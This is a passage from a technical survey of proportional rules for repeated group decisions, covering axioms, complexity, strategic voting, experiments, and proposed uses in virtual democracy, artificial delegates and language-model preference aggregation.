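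Ordinary local search can miss an FJR+ outcome. If *a* wins all three rounds in the three-voter example, switching one round to *b* gives two voters a second win, worth 1/2 each, and takes away the third voter's only win, worth 1. The PAV score does not change, so the search stops. To fix this, Teh subtracts 1/(4T³) times the worst-off voter's satisfaction from the score. The first switch takes the third voter from one win to none, which slightly raises the modified score, so the search accepts it. The next two switches raise the PAV score itself, and everybody ends with two wins. This term rewards harm to the worst-off voter, but it is so small that it matters only when PAV scores are almost tied. The method can still miss an efficient outcome, as in one example where it stops at satisfactions of 2, 1 and 1 although 2, 2 and 1 were possible.

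### Checking a finished sequence

Decisions are often made without a proportional rule. Coalition partners may negotiate them, or outside constraints may fix some of them. A minority may still want to know whether it got its share. Elkind and colleagues prove that checking whether the decisions satisfy JR, PJR or EJR is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to demonstrate once somebody identifies the neglected group, but no known method can quickly rule out such a group in every case.

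The proof turns the search for a clique, a set of people in a network who all know one another, into a check of whether an outcome satisfies weak JR. Each of the network's v people becomes a voter, and there are v rounds. In round i, person i approves only *b*, her acquaintances approve *a* and *b*, and everybody else in the network approves only *a*. Two strangers therefore approve no option in common in either of their rounds, and a group agrees on an option in every round exactly when all its members know one another. The proof then adds enough outsiders to bring the electorate to cv voters and considers an outcome in which the outsiders win every round. A group of c people from the network who agree in every round is entitled to v × c/(cv) = 1 round but receives none. The outcome therefore violates weak JR exactly when the network contains a clique of size c, and finding cliques is a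 well-known hard problem.

Surprisingly, the stronger axioms are easier to check. Phillips and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for EJR+, and Teh gives one for FJR+. An auditor checking EJR has to search for the right group, because adding a member to a group can destroy its agreement. Adding a member never lowers the counts used in FJR+, so for each level β the auditor only needs to put all voters with fewer than β wins into one group and compare the sum of its counts with nβ.

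If the friends eat French food five times, the two who prefer Indian food have no wins. Their counts add up to 5 × 2 = 10. This exceeds 5 × 1, and it equals 5 × 2 with equal counts in every week, so by this test the group should have had two dinners. Any sequence that passes the test also satisfies EJR, but a sequence that fails may satisfy it too, so the test can't settle a dispute between parties who have promised each other only EJR.

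### The cost in total satisfaction

Choosing the most popular alternative in every round maximizes total satisfaction, so proportional decisions usually reduce it. Five French dinners give a total satisfaction of 15, while three French and two Indian dinners give 13. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) measures this loss by dividing the highest possible total by the highest total that an axiom allows. In this example, the ratio is 15/13, or about 1.15, for EJR and 15/14 for JR, which requires only one Indian dinner.

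The price of an axiom is the largest ratio that any profile can produce. Teh assumes that nobody submits an empty ballot, and proves that the price of JR, PJR, EJR and EJR+ never exceeds n. When there are as many rounds as voters, the price of each is at least √n/2. For JR there is a sharper bound if T ≥ n:

price of JR ≤ T / (T − n + 2√n − 1).

With 100 voters this is about 5.3 for 100 rounds, 1.7 for 200 and 1.09 for 1,000. The bound is essentially tight.

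Teh's worst case shows why the stronger axioms behave differently. Suppose ten of 100 voters always approve the same alternative, while each of the other 90 always wants something that nobody else does. Under majority choice, the ten win every round, so over 1,000 rounds the total satisfaction is 10,000, counting one for each satisfied voter in each round. JR requires one round for each of the 90, however long the sequence is. The ten can keep the other 910, so the total is 9,190. Under PJR, each voter can claim 1,000/100 = 10 rounds. The 90 then take 900 rounds and the ten keep 100, for a total of 1,900. Doubling the number of rounds doubles every claim, so the ratio of the majority-choice total to the PJR total remains about 5.3. In such examples, this ratio grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of voters.

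This may not be much of an objection to PJR, because the total counts a voter's thousandth win as much as somebody else's first, and the sequence that maximises it leaves 90% of the electorate with nothing. The example is also extreme, with a minority of ten facing people who have nothing in common. Still, it shows that guaranteeing one round lowers the total only slightly over a long period, while guaranteeing a share of the rounds can still lower it substantially. For each of these axioms, finding the sequence with the highest total that satisfies it is NP-hard, even if the ballots never change.

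### Hiding support

The axioms apply to the ballots people submit, and a rule that compensates losing voters gives people a reason to pretend they lost. Suppose three friends use Sequential Phragmén for two dinners. In the first week they all like pizza, and in the second each wants a different restaurant. If they vote honestly, each has a load of 1/3 after the pizza, and a tie-break decides the second week. But if one of them approves only curry in the first week, pizza still wins, the other two have loads of 1/2 each, and she has none. The rule then picks her choice in the second week, so she gets a dinner she likes both times.

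This example comes from *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026), which gives a similar one for MES. There, a voter hides her support in two of three unanimous rounds and is then the only one with enough budget left to pay for the fourth.

According to *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023), such free riding is largely unavoidable when people vote on several issues, but it is risky for the voter who tries it. If two of the three friends both try this and approve only curry, curry wins by two votes to one over a dinner that everybody wanted.

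A rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise her satisfaction by casting a false ballot. Choosing the most popular alternative in each round is strategyproof but not proportional. For committee elections, Borodin and Lueger cite a computer-assisted proof by Dominik Peters that no rule is both strategyproof and proportional, even in a sense much weaker than weak JR. They find it reasonable to conjecture the same for repeated decisions, but as of March 2026 nobody had proved it.

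They reply that voters who care only about the current round can't manipulate many online rules. Under Sequential Phragmén, under MES when it leaves unaffordable rounds undecided, and under a large class of weighted rules, removing a losing alternative from a ballot never changes the winner. Adding an alternative either leaves the winner unchanged or makes the added alternative win. So a voter who dislikes the winner can't get an alternative she likes by dropping her other choices, and adding a false approval can only change the winner to another alternative she doesn't want.

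This result does not rule out free riding. The friend who hid her support for pizza lost nothing in the first week, so a voter who thinks only about that week has no reason to lie but also no reason to be honest. Even a slight interest in next week's dinner gives her a reason to lie, and people who adopt a rule of this kind usually expect to meet again. Borodin and Lueger suggest that the assumption that voters think only about the current round fits situations where the future is very uncertain, but a low load is useful whatever comes next. Uncertainty about the present round, rather than the future, seems to deter free riders, because a voter can safely hide her support only if she is confident that the option will win without it.

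A voter whose lie pays off cannot cause a violation of JR, because she has at least one win herself and any group she belongs to needs only one. PJR is easier to violate this way. For example, if 10 of 100 voters agree in 200 rounds, they can claim 20 of those rounds, but if one member's false ballots break up the group, the other nine can claim only 18.

### Taking turns

Borodin and Lueger also show that Serial Dictator, a very simple rule, is strategyproof and comes close to PJR over time. Voters take turns in a fixed order, and each round the rule picks something that the voter whose turn it is approves. Her ballot has no effect in other rounds, so she can't gain by lying. When there are few rounds, the rule can fail even weak JR. If four voters decide two rounds and the last two in line always agree, those two are entitled to 2 × 2/4 = 1 round, but voting ends before either has a turn.

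This problem shrinks as the number of rounds grows. After q full cycles every voter has had q turns, so a group S has at least q|S| satisfied rounds, while its claim before the next cycle ends is at most (q + 1)|S|. The ratio of these bounds, q/(q + 1), approaches 1 as q grows. If nobody submits an empty ballot and T is a multiple of n, Serial Dictator satisfies PJR exactly, and Phillips and colleagues prove a stronger property for this case. Any proof that strategyproofness and PJR are incompatible must therefore rely on other numbers of rounds.

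But the rule achieves this largely because PJR counts a round for the group when any member is satisfied. Suppose ten voters all approve *a* in every round, and each also approves a personal favourite that nobody else approves. Serial Dictator may pick one of these favourites every round. PJR still holds, but each voter is satisfied in only a tenth of the rounds, even though choosing *a* would have satisfied everyone in every round.

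## Experiments, and the use of these rules by AI systems

Worst cases like this one may be rare in practice, so researchers have also compared the rules on simulated and real ballots. Lackner generated 10,000 random instances with 20 voters, 20 rounds and five alternatives per round. He represented voters and alternatives as points on a plane, with 6 voters clustered around one spot and 14 around another, and drew new alternatives for each round. Each voter approved the nearest alternative and any other at most 1.5 times as far away.

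Lackner then measured how often voters reached their personal quota and how evenly they shared influence over the decisions. Approval voting, which picks the most popular alternative each round, did badly on both measures. Perpetual Equality and a lottery in which voters take turns, in random order, narrowing down the alternatives also did badly on both. Perpetual Quota did well on both and did best under most of the other distributions he tried, although in theory it allows arbitrarily long dry spells.

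Chandak and colleagues used a similar set-up to test Sequential Phragmén, MES and PAV, with 50 rounds and 1,000 trials per setting. They tried four distributions of voters: two groups of one third and two thirds, four groups, one twice as large as each of the others, a split of 20% to 80%, and two neighbouring groups of 60% and 40%. They also reanalysed real ballots from US general elections. The table shows mean results for 20 simulated voters in groups of one third and two thirds, and for 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California. Satisfaction is the share of rounds in which a voter approves the decision, and the 25th percentile is the level that a quarter of voters do not exceed.

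| Rule | Simulation: average | 25th percentile | Gini | Shasta: average | 25th percentile | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| PAV | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| MES | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
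| Perpetual Consensus | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Serial Dictator | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

In the simulation, approval voting leaves the bottom quarter with almost nothing. The proportional rules differ much less from one another than from approval voting. Serial Dictator is about as equal as the others but has the lowest average. With four groups, the Gini coefficient of approval voting rises to 0.54, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 for the other rules. When the two groups are close together and voters approve many alternatives, the choice of rule hardly matters. PAV and approval voting then both average 0.67, and their 25th percentiles are 0.39 and 0.36, respectively.

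The Shasta ballots cover 32 contests on average, from federal offices to local yes/no questions. Under PAV, the average voter wins about half a contest less, while the voter at the 25th percentile wins about three more. In 169 instances from 14 Colorado counties, the average falls from 0.58 to 0.57 and the Gini coefficient from 0.24 to 0.20.

These are good results for PAV, but nobody would hold elections this way. Each district fills every office by itself, even statewide ones, and a seat on a local board counts as much as a seat in Congress. Most contests also allowed only one choice, so the ballots don't show which other candidates a voter would have accepted.

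### Learned models as voters

In a virtual democracy, models trained on people's preferences vote on their behalf, which allows far more decisions than people could vote on themselves. Chandak and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Each person answered only 13 questions, too few for an accurate personal model, so the researchers trained one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses and gave each country one vote. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 responses from every country.

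The test had 100 rounds with 100 alternatives each, and every country model approved its favourite. When the researchers drew the alternatives at random, the countries mostly agreed, and all rules except Serial Dictator performed about equally well. They then drew from the 500 alternatives, out of 240,000, that the countries ranked most differently.

With these alternatives, the single model made the same choice as approval voting in 87% of rounds (84% in the 2025 version of the paper), as PAV in 76%, and as Perpetual Consensus in 61%. So equal samples from every country were not enough to make the single model's decisions proportional.

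| Method | Average utility | 25th percentile | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Approval voting | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| PAV | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| MES | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The Gini coefficients of the proportional rules are smaller by only 0.01 or 0.02, though Chandak and colleagues describe them as much smaller. PAV lowers average utility by 0.07 and raises the 25th percentile by 0.03, a much worse trade-off than on the US ballots. If utility is again the share of approved rounds, the figures for approval voting imply that three quarters of the countries got their single favourite out of 100 in almost every round, which is hard to reconcile with high disagreement.

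The experiment can't show how often proportional rules would matter, because the researchers chose alternatives that produced disagreement. A model of a whole country also hides minorities within that country. The utilities are the models' predictions, and nobody checked them with the people concerned. The models are simple statistical models, so a more capable single model might behave differently. Chandak and colleagues chose data on the ethics of self-driving cars because earlier work had used them, but they do not consider this a promising application.

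Learned models can also vote on behalf of people who are absent. Under many perpetual rules, an absent voter gains influence over later decisions. Suppose one of the two friends who like Indian food misses four weeks under Perpetual Consensus. The others choose French, Indian, French and French, after which each of them has a weight of 0. The absent friend's weight was never reduced, so she returns with a weight of 5 and decides the fifth dinner alone. This may be fair if she was ill, but it also rewards people for staying away.

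Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) gave each voter a delegate that learns from her past ballots and votes only when she is absent (*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*). They ran 100 simulations of 50 rounds, with groups of 14 and 6 voters and five alternatives per round. Each alternative had five features, such as its cost. Each simulated voter gave these features her own weights and approved the alternatives that scored above a threshold, with a little random noise.

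When absent voters were counted as approving nothing, dry spells became longer. They grew most under Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, and least under Sequential Phragmén. With delegates, dry spells and inequality were mostly close to their levels under full turnout, and stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half of the rounds. Beyond that point the delegates had too few ballots to learn from. The delegates' task was easier than predicting real people, because the simulated voters never changed their minds and their votes were generated by the same kind of formula that the delegates fitted.

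### Proposals for language models

*Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) proposes three uses for these rules, including virtual democracy and mixing the outputs of several language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Each token could be chosen in a round where every model approves the tokens above some probability and Sequential Phragmén picks the winner. A committee could draft a compromise document this way, with one model instructed to represent each member.

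Peters points out several obstacles. A model with little weight may win a few tokens but lose the next one in the middle of its sentence. Voting on whole sentences would avoid this, but two models rarely write exactly the same sentence, so they would seldom approve a common alternative. The method takes at least as much computation as running every model separately. Models also adapt to the text so far. If a model has instructions to use emojis but loses hundreds of rounds, it may continue in the plain style and stop voting for emojis, even though Sequential Phragmén would still give it priority.

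The remaining proposal is to apply these rules when training language models. Developers often ask people to compare possible answers to a prompt, fit a preference model to their judgements, and train the language model to score well on it. If 60% of the raters dislike emojis and 40% like them, a separate majority vote on each prompt rejects emojis every time. Peters suggests treating the prompts as rounds, so that emojis win on about 40% of them. This requires data that record which rater gave which judgement. Training also might not preserve these proportions, since a preference model fitted to data in which emojis lose 60% of the time might learn that plain answers are better. Finally, raters judge correctness as well as style, and a minority has no obvious claim to a share of the decisions about correctness.

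As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of perpetual or temporal voting rules with language models that serve several people. The closest work is *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025). They prompted a language model with each person's opinion and used its token probabilities as that person's support for a text. They then searched for the statement with the highest support from the least satisfied person. That person's perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability, averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 when they picked the best of four ordinary drafts.

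The search optimised the same quantity that the test measured, and the experiment used only three scenarios. In a separate check with 42 people, the model's probabilities correlated only weakly with the ratings people gave. Helping the least satisfied person is also a different aim from proportionality, because it does not give groups a share that matches their size. Blair and Larson do construct a lottery over statements with a proportional guarantee, but they tested it only on small artificial examples.

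Other work covers the tasks around the voting rule. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on conflicting instructions, confidential information and meetings. The best model at scheduling found a valid time in 80% of cases overall, and its success rate fell from 85% to 75% when participants revealed only part of their availability. An assistant that makes such mistakes could submit the wrong ballots even when the voting rule is good. The study set fixed priorities between users and left the general problem of combining preferences to future work. *Fair Agents* (2026) proposes a framework in which language models represent different interests and a voting rule combines their preferences.

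Telling an assistant to be fair is probably not enough. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that language models apply different standards of fairness to a division of goods depending on what they are asked to decide. Unless the group chooses a rule explicitly, the standard may change from one request to the next.

### Planning a week

Teh introduces FJR+ with the example of an AI assistant that plans a week of activities. Suppose seven people are on a seven-day trip. Four want to hike every day. The other three want to visit museums, which are open only from Monday to Thursday, and from Friday to Sunday each of them wants something different. The rules give these plans:

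| Rule | What the assistant needs | Monday to Thursday | Friday to Sunday | Good days per hiker | Good days per museum-goer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | today's ballots | 4 hikes | 3 hikes | 7 | 0 |
| Sequential Phragmén | ballots so far | 2 hikes, 2 museums | 3 hikes | 5 | 2 |
| MES | ballots so far and length of trip | 4 hikes | one choice for each museum-goer | 4 | 1 |
| PAV | all ballots in advance | 1 hike, 3 museums | 3 hikes | 4 | 3 |

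PAV is best for the museum-goers because it can put the museum visits on the days when museums are open. MES does worse than Sequential Phragmén even though it uses more information. A hike costs each hiker 1/4 and a museum visit costs each museum-goer 1/3, so MES picks hikes until the hikers run out of money on Thursday, when the museums are about to close. The resulting plan satisfies EJR. The three museum-goers agree on four days, and 4 × 3/7 rounds down to 1, so EJR requires only that one of them have one good day. The plan fails Teh's test for FJR+. Day by day, the largest agreeing subgroups of the three have 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 members. The total of 15 is more than 7 × 2, so one of them should have had at least two good days.

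If the group votes every morning, Sequential Phragmén is therefore the safer choice, and it stays proportional if the trip ends early. MES makes more sense when the length is certain and the groups agree every day, because its weak EJR guarantee then applies. If everyone can fill in all the ballots on Sunday evening, the assistant can use PAV or Teh's modified search. If rain changes the options on Wednesday, the assistant can search again over the remaining days, but the EJR guarantee may fail because the proof relies on being able to change any round.

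Even when voting is automated, future issues and preferences may be unknown. Borodin and Lueger point out that in a virtual democracy, issues may arise in real time, and people may want to update the instructions to their models as their opinions change. Either would require an online rule.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Every round counts equally, and approval ballots don't show which day matters most to a museum-goer. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues by importance or letting voters report numerical utilities, and note that some issues may matter especially to minorities. Lackner suggests deciding in favour of those who find an issue critical and giving priority later to those who yielded. Both ideas need people to report honestly how much they care, which they may not do if they gain from exaggerating.

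Chandak and colleagues note that when decisions are linked, voters under an online rule can adjust their ballots to earlier results. This works for a hiker who gets tired of hiking, but less well for Peters's emoji model, where the adjustment removes the minority's wishes from the ballots.

The theorems also assume that the same voters take part throughout. Under Sequential Phragmén, each of the five friends has a load of 10 after 50 weeks of dinners. If a sixth friend joins with a load of 0 and wants only Thai food, she wins the next ten dinners in a row. If she starts with a load of 10 like the others, French food wins the next dinner. Lackner leaves open how to treat newcomers and absentees, and expects each rule to need its own answer.

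Wrong predictions do more damage under a rule that takes past decisions into account. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a museum-goer enjoys hiking, and hiking wins. She doesn't get the day she wanted, and Sequential Phragmén may also add to her load for that decision, which lowers her priority later. The decisions would still satisfy PJR, because the axiom applies to the predicted preferences. Letting people correct their models helps with future rounds, but somebody would also have to correct the recorded loads. Blair and Larson found that predictions improved when the model received more of a person's written opinion, so asking people for more detail may help.

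Finally, somebody has to decide who counts as a voter. In the Moral Machine experiment, a small country has the same vote as a large one. When several language models write a text together, anyone who can add a second copy of a model doubles its share. Majority rule is less sensitive to this, since a few extra votes for a minority change nothing until the minority is close to half. Peters would let users assign weights to the models, but acknowledges that choosing them is difficult when the models stand for ethical views. Chandak and colleagues cite a proposal for an imaginary parliament for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true, so the weights come from her own beliefs, whereas a group would first have to agree on its weights.
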